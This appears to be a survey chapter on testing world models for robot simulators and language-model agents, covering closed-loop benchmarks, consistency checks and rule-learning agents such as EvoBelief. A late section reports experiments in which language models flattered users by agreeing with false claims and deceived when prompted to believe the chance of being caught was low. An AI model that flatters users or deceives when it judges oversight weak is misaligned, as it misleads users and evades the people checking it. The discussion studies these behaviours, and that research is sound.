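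Training on fixed data can work if the data covers a wide enough range of situations. Chen and colleagues had one agent seek situations where several copies of its world model disagreed. Passive agents that trained on its data generally outperformed the agent that had collected it, and in some tasks they matched an ordinary Active agent. In harder tasks, much of this exploratory data was irrelevant, and a mixture of exploring and pursuing the task could work better. In a few tasks, the Passive agent learned faster than the Active one even without exploratory data, because it could learn from successful attempts from the start.

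### Valid turns and failed detours

Data from experts cover even fewer situations. Chen and colleagues treated the second half of the Active agent's data, collected after it had become skilled, as expert data and trained a Passive agent on that alone. Its simulator made larger errors when the agent acted, and the agent did worse than one trained on all the data. An expert rarely drops a cup, so expert recordings contain little about what happens after a robot drops one.

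An earlier study, by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in 2024, found a similar weakness in a network trained on taxi routes. The network chose valid turns when continuing a route on its own but failed when forced to take detours. The study also proposed two checks on whether such a network tracks its location. As Yu and colleagues describe them, the first tests whether the network treats two histories alike if they lead to the same state, and the second tests whether it separates histories that leave different futures possible. Under the first check, for example, two routes to the same street corner should allow the same next turns. A network could learn which turns usually follow each familiar route without learning that the routes meet, and then fail when a detour brings it to a familiar corner by an unfamiliar route.

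Later work found a related fault in simulators for robots. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* keeps a recorded starting point and outcome fixed, varies the action slightly, and measures how closely the simulator's prediction for each action matches the outcome. For some of the altered actions, the prediction matched more closely than it did for the action that had produced the outcome. When the researchers executed those altered actions, the results were farther from the recorded outcome. A planner aiming for that outcome would therefore have chosen a worse action than the recorded one.

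To fix this, the paper's method searches for such actions during training. For each recorded action, it finds a nearby one that the simulator rates higher, and it penalises the simulator if, on average, the predicted results of these alternatives match the recorded outcomes better than those of the recorded actions. In a strict version of a task of moving between two rooms, this raised one model's success rate from 82.0% to 95.8% and another's from 73.8% to 79.4%. The method needed no new actions in the environment, because the recordings already showed which action had led to each outcome.

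An inaccurate simulator can pass any number of tests on expert actions, because those tests don't check its predictions for actions the expert avoided.

### Testing a simulator against its environment

In an open-loop test, a simulator predicts what follows a recorded history, and each new prediction starts from the real record. In a closed-loop test, a policy acts on scenes the simulator has generated, so an early error changes what the policy does later. Yu and colleagues note that many simulators do well in open-loop tests but much worse in closed-loop ones.

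They propose the following steps for evaluating any simulator that researchers present as a basis for decisions:

1. State which tasks, actions and decisions the simulator is meant to support.
2. Start from the same situation several times, take a different action each time, and check whether the simulator predicts the differences.
3. Run policies of varying quality in closed loop in the simulator, run them in the environment too, and compare their results. Include policies unlike those that produced the training data.
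4. Use the simulator to improve a policy, and check whether the policy also improves in the environment.
5. Search for the plans that the simulator rates highest, execute those that are safe, and report the exploitability gap.

Realistic video shouldn't make up for failing these tests. Yu and colleagues cite two benchmarks, WorldArena and RoboWM-Bench, in which the simulators with the best-looking video were not reliably the most useful. For real robots, where every trial takes time, they suggest a smaller version of the tests that uses a few repeated starting positions and three to five policies, and checks whether the plans the simulator rates highest succeed. They acknowledge that this gives weaker evidence.

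In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of the third kind, examining how policies fail as well as how often. They ran five robot policies on 20 two-armed tasks, 50 times per task, in RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator that stood in for reality. They then ran the same policies from matching starting scenes in seven learned simulators. They also repeated all the RoboTwin runs to see how much results vary by chance.

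| Measure | RoboTwin rerun | Best learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of policies' success rates | 0.942 | 0.597 |
| Correlation of how often policies fail at each stage | 0.903 | 0.095 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 6.1 points | 15.9 points |
| Correct direction of change when an object moves | 100% | 68.5% |
| Correct direction of change when an object turns | 95% | 59.0% |
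| Correct direction of change when an object's size changes | 100% | 75.8% |

DW05 had the best correlation of any simulator for success rates, but its correlation for the stages at which policies fail was only 0.052. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed 66% of the time while grasping the small block and 16% of the time while placing it. In another simulator, DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer relying on it would work on the wrong problem.

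The last three rows of the table come from 60 pairs of nearby conditions where a policy's success rate differed sharply between the two conditions. In one pair, a policy always succeeded with a bottle at one angle and always failed when the bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Four simulators predicted that the policy would do better after the turn, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across all pairs and simulators, 95.2% of the predicted changes were too small.

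The simulators may misplace some boundaries between success and failure rather than blur them. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs where success changed sharply in RoboTwin. A simulator that put an equally sharp change at a slightly different angle would also predict too small a change for those pairs. Either error could lead someone to trust a policy in conditions where it fails. Because the benchmark keeps the policies fixed, it doesn't measure how much worse the errors would become if a planner searched for them.

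### Checking predictions by their consistency

A robot can't run a benchmark before every movement, so researchers have looked for quicker signs that a prediction is unreliable. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, study networks that propose an action and predict the scene it will lead to. They define action-state consistency as

c = exp(−0.1 × d),

where d is the average squared difference between the predicted scene and the scene observed after the action, measured in the network's compressed representation of images. A perfect prediction scores 1. Despite its name, this score is a graded form of the prediction check, because the robot has to act before anyone can calculate it.

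Successful attempts usually had higher scores than failed ones. Ruan and colleagues tested two networks, Cosmos-Policy on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and LingBot-VA on RoboTwin 2.0. Using the score to tell success from failure gave an AUC of 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. However, they calculated these figures only for tasks in which successes had a higher average score than failures, so the AUC would probably be lower across all tasks.

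In some of the remaining tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed attempts scored higher than successful ones. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to what they call background collapse, in which the robot stalls, nothing in the scene moves, and the network correctly predicts that nothing will move. These attempts score high because a motionless scene is easy to predict.

A simulator's internal representation can also collapse, so that the network converts every scene into the same code. It can then predict the next code perfectly without learning anything about the world. *Action-Consequence Alignment* notes that training only for accurate prediction allows this collapse. In its experiments, a planner using a model trained that way succeeded in 11% of attempts at a reaching task, compared with 14% for random actions.

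Ruan and colleagues also developed a version of the score that is internal to the model and requires no action. It works as follows:

1. The network generates eight candidate plans, each with a predicted future scene.
2. It averages the eight predicted scenes.
3. The robot carries out the plan whose predicted scene is closest to the average.

Averaging is meant to cancel some of the individual errors. Suppose four plans come with predictions that a cup will end up 10, 11, 12 and 31 centimetres away. The average is 16, so the robot chooses the plan with the closest prediction, 12. The prediction of 31 may be a mistake, or it may be correct for an unusual plan. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the predictions share.

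On RoboCasa, robots that chose plans this way succeeded in 67.3% of trials, up from 66.6%. On RoboTwin 2.0, they succeeded in 93.0%, up from 90.2%. The first gain is about eight more successes in 1,200 trials. If the trials were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gain. The second gain, about 14 more successes in 500 trials, is 1.6 standard errors. But success rates rose for both networks as the number of candidate plans increased from one to eight, which is some evidence that the method helps.

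Ruan and colleagues compared it with two alternatives on RoboCasa. Choosing the plan with the highest predicted value scored 67.4%. Trying every plan, resetting the scene each time, and choosing the one with the most accurate prediction scored 68.0%. The second alternative uses real outcomes, but it requires resetting the scene, which is rarely possible for robots outside a simulator.

### The forward-inverse cycle

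Another internal check uses two models that work in opposite directions. A forward model predicts the scene that an action will lead to. An inverse model starts from two scenes and works out which action would lead from the first to the second. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, combine them in a cycle:

1. A generator trained partly on videos without action labels proposes several plausible future scenes.
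2. The inverse model works out an action that should lead to each scene.
3. The forward model, which is the simulator under test, predicts what each action will lead to.
4. The system measures the mismatch between each proposed scene and the corresponding prediction.
5. The robot carries out the action with the largest mismatch, and both models learn from the result.

Steps 1 to 4 happen inside the models, and only step 5 is a real test. The system uses the mismatch to choose which action to try, so the robot deliberately acts where its simulator seems least reliable.

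Starting with a plausible scene avoids giving the inverse model a scene unlike any it has learned from. If a system instead started with an action, predicted the resulting scene, and used the inverse model to recover the action, a poor simulator might predict such a scene, and the recovered action would then mean little.

Liu and colleagues argue that other internal checks, such as comparing the predictions of several copies of a simulator, work worst in unexplored situations, where a check is most necessary. The copies tend to make the same mistakes there. An inverse model's task is easier than the simulator's because it can ignore most of the scene. To infer how a gripper moved, it needs information about only the gripper and perhaps one object, whereas the simulator must predict everything in view. In a simple grid world, Liu and colleagues trained both on scenes with six objects and tested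 them on scenes with up to 14. The simulator's accuracy fell quickly as they added objects, while the inverse model's stayed about the same.

Across nine tasks, the method needed about half as much data as the alternatives. In a grid world, it selected training data about as well as an ideal method given the simulator's true errors. In a robot task with new objects and interactions, policies trained with the improved simulator performed about 22% better.

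The cycle can still miss an error that both models share. Suppose the forward model predicts that a box will slide k centimetres for each newton of force, and the inverse model calculates the force by dividing the distance by k. For a proposed slide of distance D, the inverse model gives a force of D/k, and the forward model predicts a slide of

k × (D/k) = D.

The mismatch is zero whatever the value of k. If both models have learned k = 10 from recordings of empty boxes, both will imply that one newton moves a full box ten centimetres, even if it really moves five. One push would reveal the error, but the system chooses the action with the largest mismatch, so it won't favour that push.

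This can happen because both models learn about actions from the same labelled recordings. The additional videos help the generator propose realistic scenes, but they don't record the forces involved. Letting the inverse model ignore irrelevant objects doesn't help either, because the error concerns the box itself.

### When a prediction is reliable enough to act on

When a robot's plan fails, it may be unclear what to fix. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate the agent's loss into what it would lose even with a perfect world model, because of flaws in how it makes decisions, and the additional loss from using the model it has. They prove that records of the agent's normal behaviour aren't always enough to separate the two.

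The driver's planner, for example, sends the driver over Station Bridge in 18 minutes when Quarry Lane would take 9. Suppose the planner compares routes only by how long they take to reach the river. In one town, Quarry Lane saves the nine minutes before the river. The planner would have chosen it with a correct map, so the map caused the whole loss. In another town, Quarry Lane saves the nine minutes after the river. The planner would have missed that saving even with a correct map, so its share of the loss is the full nine minutes. The trips over Station Bridge are identical in both towns, so any estimate of the planner's share based on those trips alone must be wrong by at least 4.5 minutes in one of them. Driving down Quarry Lane and timing both halves of the trip would show which town the driver is in.

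Zhu and colleagues also prove that accuracy alone doesn't make a model safe to rely on. If two actions are nearly equal in value, an arbitrarily small error can reverse their order. Conversely, a model can be completely wrong about details that don't affect the payoff and still value every policy correctly. They therefore ask whether a model is reliable enough for a particular decision, which they represent as a choice between a familiar policy and a proposed one:

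true advantage ≥ predicted advantage − error bound for the new policy − error bound for the familiar one.

Suppose a simulator predicts an 80% success rate for a new way of lifting a cup and 70% for the usual way. If its predictions could be wrong by at most four percentage points for the new way and three for the usual way, the new way is better by at least three points, and the robot can adopt it. If the prediction for the new way could be wrong by up to eight points, the new way might be worse by one point, so the robot should keep the usual way and test the simulator further. In practice, the rule also subtracts an allowance for error in estimating the predicted advantage.

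These bounds grow quickly with the length of the plan. Suppose a task offers a reward of up to 1 at each step, and the simulator's probability for any event at the next step is wrong by at most one percentage point. The bound on the error in total reward is then 0.45 out of a possible 10 over ten steps, and 12.25 out of a possible 50 over 50 steps. Comparing two plans can double these figures, so even an accurate simulator may not be enough to justify a long plan.

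Zhu and colleagues used the rule on 11,520 decisions in small artificial worlds with 16 situations and four actions. It reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%. In a separate experiment, targeted tests raised accuracy in deciding whether the agent or its model was at fault from 50.25%, about chance, to 100%. Zhu and colleagues also applied a calibrated version of the rule to language-model agents that use software tools, and it did better than always accepting the world model's suggestions.

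The main difficulty is getting the error bound. One method is to test every action in every situation, which makes the bound valid for any number of later decisions. By Zhu and colleagues' formula, a four-step task in one of these worlds could require about 5,700 trials of each action in each situation, or about 362,000 in total. That many trials would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a perfect simulator could be used to justify a plan that is better by one unit of reward out of a possible four. Justifying a plan with half that advantage would take four times as many trials.

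A less demanding method estimates the bound from past decisions whose true results are known. It can keep the rate of harmful approvals below a chosen level, but only if new decisions resemble the past ones. A planner that searches for the highest predictions may produce decisions quite unlike them.

Neither method finds the actions that a simulator underrates. The rule requires more testing when the simulator predicts a benefit but the error bound is too large. When the simulator predicts no benefit, the rule sets the proposal aside, so an error like the missing bridge at Quarry Lane remains uncorrected.

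## Experiments with language-model agents

A robot's simulator is a separate program, so researchers can record its prediction before the robot moves. But a language model that controls an agent can choose an action without writing down a prediction. To run the action test on such an agent, researchers first have to find out what it predicts, and one way is to infer this from its choices.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

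Suppose we want to know how likely a driver thinks a delay is at Station Bridge, where boats hold up traffic on half of all mornings. For every r from 0 to 100, we ask the driver to bet on whether the next 100 crossings will have at most r delays or more than r. A driver who knows the true chance bets on "more than r" up to r = 49 and on "at most r" from r = 50, because 50 is the median number of delays. A driver who trusts the map's figure of 10% switches at r = 10. The switching point therefore shows the driver's estimate to within about one percentage point.

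Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this idea into a theorem about agents that pursue goals. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between two such sequences. To estimate the probability P that an action leads to a certain state, their algorithm gives the agent the goal of trying the action many times and reaching that state either at most r times or more than r times. The agent's actions show which option it is pursuing, and the algorithm looks for the value of r at which the agent switches.

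The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The estimate then satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

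For the drawbridge, P is 0.5. If an agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points of the truth. If it does only half as well as possible, but on goals of up to 10,001 steps, the estimate is within one point. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore know its environment well, even if it often fails. But the first agent may not know that a rare event with a true probability of 1% can happen at all, because the estimate for that event can be off by up to 1.5 points.

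Richens and colleagues also proved that you can learn nothing about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate goals, even if the agent is optimal. For example, a driver choosing a bridge for a single trip needs to know which bridge is best, but not how much better it is than the others.

The theorem assumes that the agent is competent, so the recovered model is close to the truth, and the method can't be used to find a false model. Richens and colleagues also give a version that assumes only that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same algorithm then recovers that model, including its mistakes. It would recover the 10% estimate from the driver who switches at r = 10, and bets about Quarry Lane would show that the driver expects no crossing there. Somebody would still have to drive down the lane to find out that this expectation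 is wrong. This version also assumes that the agent has a world model and acts on it consistently, which may be what is in doubt.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, a simplified algorithm recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though every agent broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem doesn't cover agents that see only part of their environment, as language-model agents usually do.

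### Writing the model down as testable rules

EvoBelief, Wang and colleagues' system, which fixes its criteria before each experiment, avoids the problem by keeping its world model outside the language model. The language model proposes actions and makes initial predictions, and its parameters never change. A separate program stores what the agent learns as rules of the form "under condition C, action A produces Y". A rule starts as a hypothesis, which is added when an outcome contradicts a prediction or when the answer to an open question would change the agent's next action.

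The program can't approve a hypothesis based only on the event that suggested it. In most of the experiments, a rule needs support from at least two episodes and two different sets of objects before it can guide actions, and at least one of those episodes must be independent of any decision the rule influenced. When the agent succeeds by following a rule, the program records the success but doesn't count it as new support. Otherwise a rule could build up a long record from cases the agent chose because of it, as the driver's map does with every trip over Station Bridge. Failures do count, and the program can narrow, suspend or retire a rule in response.

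EvoBelief is the closest implementation of the action test with a language model, and it has the same limitation. It runs an experiment only if the result could change a decision and no approved rule already answers the question. If the driver had an approved rule that Quarry Lane ends at the water, EvoBelief would not run an experiment to test it.

Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with a frozen world model, which had the same language model and initial predictions but no learned rules. They used 134 household tasks in ALFWorld and 90 laboratory tasks in ScienceWorld, two simulations that the agent controls through text.

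| Benchmark and language model | Success with frozen world model | Success with EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 66.4% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| ScienceWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7% | 64.4% |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 71.1% |

One ALFWorld task was to put a cool mug in a cabinet. The frozen version, which could not refit its model, predicted that the command to cool the mug with the fridge would work from across the kitchen. The command did nothing, and the agent used up its 50 decisions without recovering. EvoBelief had originally made the same error, but it could refit its model when a prediction failed. It had already learned from bread and lettuce that the command works only at the open fridge, so it walked there first and finished the task in ten decisions.

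The frozen version is a weak baseline because it learns nothing from one task to the next. WorldEvolver, an earlier system that updates its world model from stored experience, came closer to EvoBelief. When both systems could also look up past episodes, EvoBelief led by between four and ten percentage points, but chance could easily explain the lead in three of the four comparisons. ALFWorld is also much easier for newer language models. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 96% of its unseen tasks using the framework from *Think Once, Act Fast*.

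The two benchmarks also tested different parts of the system. In ALFWorld, EvoBelief ran no experiments and learned its rules from ordinary tasks. In ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 used 424 actions for experiments, but approved rules guided only 14 decisions.

### Hidden changes and unknown laws

A rule can also become false after the agent has learned it. Wang and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid, where an agent has to unlock a door between two rooms and lift a box on the far side within 24 steps. There are three keys. The red one matches the door but never works. The blue one works for the first 20 episodes, and then, without any announcement, only the green one does. Two versions of the task had a further surprise:

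| Version | Frozen world model, before and after the switch | EvoBelief, before and after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Only the working key changes | 48.3% and 50.0% | 83.3% and 78.3% |
| The box lifts only with the door shut and the agent's hands empty | 0% and 0% | 61.7% and 95.0% |
| The key unlocks the door, but only an empty hand opens it | 1.7% and 0% | 78.3% and 81.7% |

Wang and colleagues designed the last two versions so that a language model's expectations would be wrong and 24 steps would be too few to find the answer by chance, which explains the scores near zero. They also used those layouts while developing the system. On new layouts, EvoBelief succeeded in 69.6% of episodes and the frozen version in 1.3%.

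In one series of episodes, the rule about the blue key failed at the first decision of episode 21 and again in episode 22. EvoBelief then discarded the old evidence and resumed experimenting. It succeeded again in episode 24, and in episode 26 it approved a new rule about the green key.

The agent noticed the change because its plan stopped working. If the red key had started to work while the blue key still did, the old plan would have kept working, and the agent would have had no reason to try the red key, even if it was usually closer.

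DiscoveryWorld, a set of simulated research problems, requires the agent to find a law that it can't already know. In the Reactor Lab problems, a reactor starts only if the agent tunes it to within 2 Hz of a frequency that depends on a property of a crystal. EvoBelief measures several crystals, fits rival formulas and records their predictions before trying a new crystal. In one case, its formula for the frequency was 99.01 times the crystal's density plus 102.24. For a crystal it had not yet tried, the formula predicted 6,172.69 Hz, and the reactor started at 6,173 Hz. The frequencies in these problems ranged from about 1,400 to 7,300 Hz, so a random guess would have had roughly a 1 in 1,500 chance of starting the reactor.

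EvoBelief completed 10 of the 12 normal problems and 7 of the 12 harder ones. Three other agents completed none. EvoBelief failed to confirm a law in six of the 24 problems. In five of these, the frequency depended on a radiation reading with random background noise, and in the sixth, none of the rival formulas survived within the budget for experiments. EvoBelief completed none of the ten problems it tried when it was given a law learned on other problems and could not experiment.

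The other set of problems involves working out which soil nutrients make a seed grow, and it shows how a test can reject a true model. An early version of EvoBelief found the correct rule but retired it because nothing had grown in a patch of soil that had no seed in it. That version completed none of its six problems. The revised version counts a missing plant as evidence only after the agent has put a seed in the soil and waited long enough. It completed 9 of 12 normal problems and 10 of 12 harder ones, compared with 6 and 9 for the best of the other agents, a difference that could be due to chance.

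### What the ablations isolate

Wang and colleagues removed parts of EvoBelief to see which ones it needed in MiniGrid. Its success rate fell from 79.2% to 0.4% without experiments, and fell just as far when the planner couldn't use any learned rules.

Another variant ran the experiments and learned the rules but never carried out a plan based on them. It still succeeded in 57.1% of episodes, compared with 69.6% for the full system on the same layouts. In one episode, 12 of its 14 actions were steps in experiments, during which it picked up the working key, opened the door and shut it again from the far side. Much of EvoBelief's success in MiniGrid therefore came from exploring while testing its rules, and planning with the rules added less.

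The strict accounting of evidence made almost no difference. When a rule could guide actions after its first supporting result, the success rate was 68.3%. Wang and colleagues report this as a null result and point out that MiniGrid is deterministic. An action that works once under the right conditions will work again, so a second confirmation adds little. Independent confirmation should matter more in environments where a wrong rule can succeed by luck, but this ablation can't measure that benefit.

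### Using a simulator to confirm a guess

EvoBelief's experiments take place in the environment where the agent has to act, but an agent can also consult a simulator first. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. Nine models that process text and images, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, could simulate an action before taking it. In four tasks involving games, navigation and robot arms, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

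Average success nevertheless fell for six of the nine models, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. Agents often planned repeatedly without making progress. When Qian and colleagues forced the agents to simulate every action before taking it, average performance fell in all four tasks. An accurate world model therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions, because the agent also has to run useful simulations and act on the results.

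A different problem appeared when the models used a video generator as the simulator to answer questions about pictures. A model would often form a guess and prompt the generator to show it. If the guess was wrong, the generator could still produce a plausible scene that matched it, and the model became more confident in its mistake. Similarly, a driver who requests a video of the view from Mill Bridge will get a convincing bridge whether or not it exists, so the video is no evidence either way.

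Qian and colleagues identified this pattern by sorting cases by likely cause, with help from GPT-4o. The generator helped about as often as it hurt, so accuracy barely changed. They suggest that an agent should simulate several possible answers and choose the one that best matches what it has observed. EvoBelief follows a similar principle when it tests rival rules, because a result that all the rivals predicted supports none of them. But comparing simulations can't correct an error in the simulator, while driving to Mill Bridge would.

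### Whether better predictions lead to better actions

EvoBelief's rules improved its predictions as well as its success rate. On 1,500 ALFWorld actions that the system had not learned from, the share of outcomes it predicted exactly rose from 65.7% to 76.1%. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act better because they predict better in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They studied a different method, which trains the language model itself to predict what it will observe next.

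They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, under three conditions. One copy earned a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the true next observation. For another, they replaced the true observation with one from a different moment, so the model learned to predict the wrong thing. The third got its rewards from a coin toss. These are the results in ALFWorld when the agent could choose from a list of permitted actions:

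| Training | Correct predictions | Success in a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on true observations raised single-attempt success by 25.8 percentage points, but training on mismatched observations raised it by 23.1 points despite making predictions much worse. Without the list of actions, the model trained on true observations did worse than the other two models. A second method, which trains the model on a teacher's word probabilities, also gave similar success rates with true and mismatched observations.

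All three kinds of training made the agent less repetitive. The untrained model spent about a quarter of its steps in repetitive loops, compared with 2–3% for the trained models. The trained models also compared alternative actions more often. In one example, a model trained on mismatched observations wrote that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, then tried it anyway and succeeded.

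The action test assumes that the agent acts on the prediction under examination. If an agent writes down one prediction but chooses its action for other reasons, the outcome can show that the prediction was wrong without showing anything about how the agent decides. EvoBelief helps with this problem because its program records which rule changed which action. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in ALFWorld, rules changed 324 decisions, and the predicted effect followed in 265 of them. In most of the other cases, the agent couldn't observe part of what the rule had predicted.

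The audit doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The small model failed most of its attempts, so it was far from the competence the theorem assumes. An agent's choices may also reflect knowledge missing from its written predictions. The audit also doesn't rule out that accurate prediction can help. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gupta and others, which found that models with a more accurate internal picture of a Rubik's cube gained more from later training.

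### Sycophancy as a self-confirming belief

*Epistemic Traps*, which applies the theory of misspecified models to AI systems, starts from behaviour and attributes a false world model to the agent. One of its subjects is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In the paper's model, an agent can agree with a user's false claim or correct it. Agreeing earns a reward with probability p, and correcting with probability q. The agent believes that these probabilities add up to one, so if it estimates the first as θ, it assumes the second is 1 − θ.

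If the agent agrees with users a share s of the time, the best-fitting estimate is

θ = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

The agent agrees with the user if θ is above one half and corrects the user if it is below. Suppose agreeing earns a reward 60% of the time and correcting earns one 80% of the time. An agent that always agrees will correctly learn that θ is 0.6, but it will then conclude that correcting would earn a reward only 40% of the time (1 − θ). Its model is self-confirming because this pessimism about correcting keeps the agent from trying it. An agent that starts by correcting users learns that θ is 0.2 and continues to correct them.

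If the rewards are 20% for agreeing and 40% for correcting, the agent keeps switching between the two, like the monopolist who could never settle on a price. Always agreeing gives a θ of 0.2, which favours correcting, but always correcting gives a θ of 0.6, which favours agreeing.

*Epistemic Traps* reports experiments on six models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families. In each of 50 rounds, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose to agree or correct. It then received a score of 1 or 0. The prompt included the results of the last ten rounds. The researchers repeated this for 100 combinations of p and q, with ten runs of each, and found roughly the four regions that the theory predicts:

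| Reward for agreeing | Reward for correcting | Prediction | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Always corrects | Models rarely agreed |
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Always agrees | Models agreed nearly every time |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Settles on either | Rates of agreement varied widely |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Keeps switching | Models switched most often |

Unlike the models, an agent that already knew both probabilities would correct users whenever correcting earned more, including in the example with rewards of 60% and 80%. The paper concludes that the models' behaviour comes from a false model in which agreement and honesty are opposites.

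### Whether the behaviour reveals the belief

The models had explicit instructions to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to use the history to see what earned it. Under those instructions, a model that agrees that the earth is flat may only be trying to raise its score. Its choice doesn't show that it believes the claim, or that it would agree with a user without the score.

The choices also don't show that the models believe the two rewards must add up to one. An agent without that false belief would produce the same four regions if it estimated each reward separately from the last ten rounds, assumed 50% for any action it hadn't tried in that time, and picked the action with the higher estimate. If only one action earns a reward more than half the time, the agent soon settles on it. If both do, it tends to stay with whichever it tried first. If neither does, it keeps switching to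 the other action once that action's failures have dropped out of the history. This agent can represent the true rewards, and its mistakes come from too little exploration and a short memory. The experiments therefore count against an agent that already knows the rewards, but not against an ordinary learner that has to discover them.

A different choice could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a model has agreed with the user in each of the last ten rounds and earned nine rewards. If it treats the chances of reward for agreeing and for correcting as adding up to one, it will estimate the chance for correcting at about 10%. If it estimates the two separately, its estimate for correcting will still be about 50%. We could then offer it a choice between correcting the user and a lottery with a known 30% chance of the same reward. It would take the lottery if its estimate were 10% and correct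 the user if it were 50%. Behaviour can reveal a belief, as in the bets about Station Bridge, but only if the competing beliefs lead to different choices.

In a second set of experiments, on deception, the researchers tried to set the models' beliefs directly. Honesty earned 10 points, successful deception earned 100, and getting caught lost 100. Deception therefore scores higher on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. One system prompt led the model to treat this chance as at most 10%, and another as at least 90%. The models deceived almost every time with the first prompt, even as the true chance approached 100%, and almost never with the second, even when the true chance was zero. With a third prompt, which allowed anything from 10% to 60%, the rate of deception was in between and fell as the true risk rose.

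The paper proposes using the second result for safety by building agents that can't represent a low chance of getting caught. This would deliberately give them a pessimistic error that no experience could correct.

The first result is harder to interpret. If the chance of getting caught were 10% or less, the probability of ten catches in a row would be at most one in ten billion. A model that goes on deceiving after that may be unable to revise its belief, or it may be playing the part the prompt assigned it. We could find out by rewarding the model for betting correctly on whether its next deception will succeed. If it bets that it will get caught and deceives anyway, the prompt has changed its behaviour without changing its prediction.

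## Consistency checks on language models

A bet on the next deception is settled as soon as the deception succeeds or fails, but many questions people ask language models won't have an answer for years. In the meantime, a static consistency check can find errors by comparing a model's answers with one another. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the next World Cup but a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage.

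### From chess to forecasting

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this kind of check for AI systems whose answers people can't grade, either because the system is better than any human or because nobody knows the truth yet. The tester finds groups of questions whose true answers must fit together in a known way, then looks for groups where the model's answers don't. In those groups, at least one of the answers is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

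The first test used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person and rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. It changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions.

Another of their checks resembles an action test. The program recommends a move, the tester plays it, and the program rates the new position. The first rating was already based on the best play by both sides, so the rating should hardly change. In a position from a master-level game, however, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to zero after its recommended move was played. Unlike a real action test, this check relies on the program to judge the result, so it can't detect a misjudgement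 that persists after the move.

Fluri and colleagues then asked two language models to forecast events up to 2050. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted it as strong if it was above 0.2:

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
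| A sports record can't get worse over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simple rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. When a prompt told it to consider each question together with its opposite, its strong violations of the negation rule fell to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose to 17.3%. Reducing one kind of inconsistency didn't make the model more consistent in general.

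### Generating related questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the process:

1. Collect forecasting questions from prediction websites and news articles.
2. Have a language model write related questions. From one question, it writes the negation and a paraphrase. From two questions on related subjects, it writes combinations, such as whether both events will happen.
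3. Have a language model reject any group whose wording breaks the intended logic, such as a "negation" that leaves some outcomes uncovered.
4. Put each question to the forecaster separately.
5. Measure how far its answers are from fitting together.

They used ten rules. With F for the forecaster's stated probability, the negation, paraphrase and conditional rules are:

- F(P) + F(not P) = 1
- F(P) = F(P reworded)
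- F(P) × F(Q if P happens) = F(both P and Q)

For example, a forecaster might give a bill a 50% chance of passing the lower house and a 40% chance of passing the upper house if it passes the lower. The forecaster must then give the bill a 20% chance of passing both. If it gives 35%, it fails the conditional check.

### The arbitrage measure

Comparing violations of different rules requires a common unit. Paleka and colleagues use the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecaster's probabilities.

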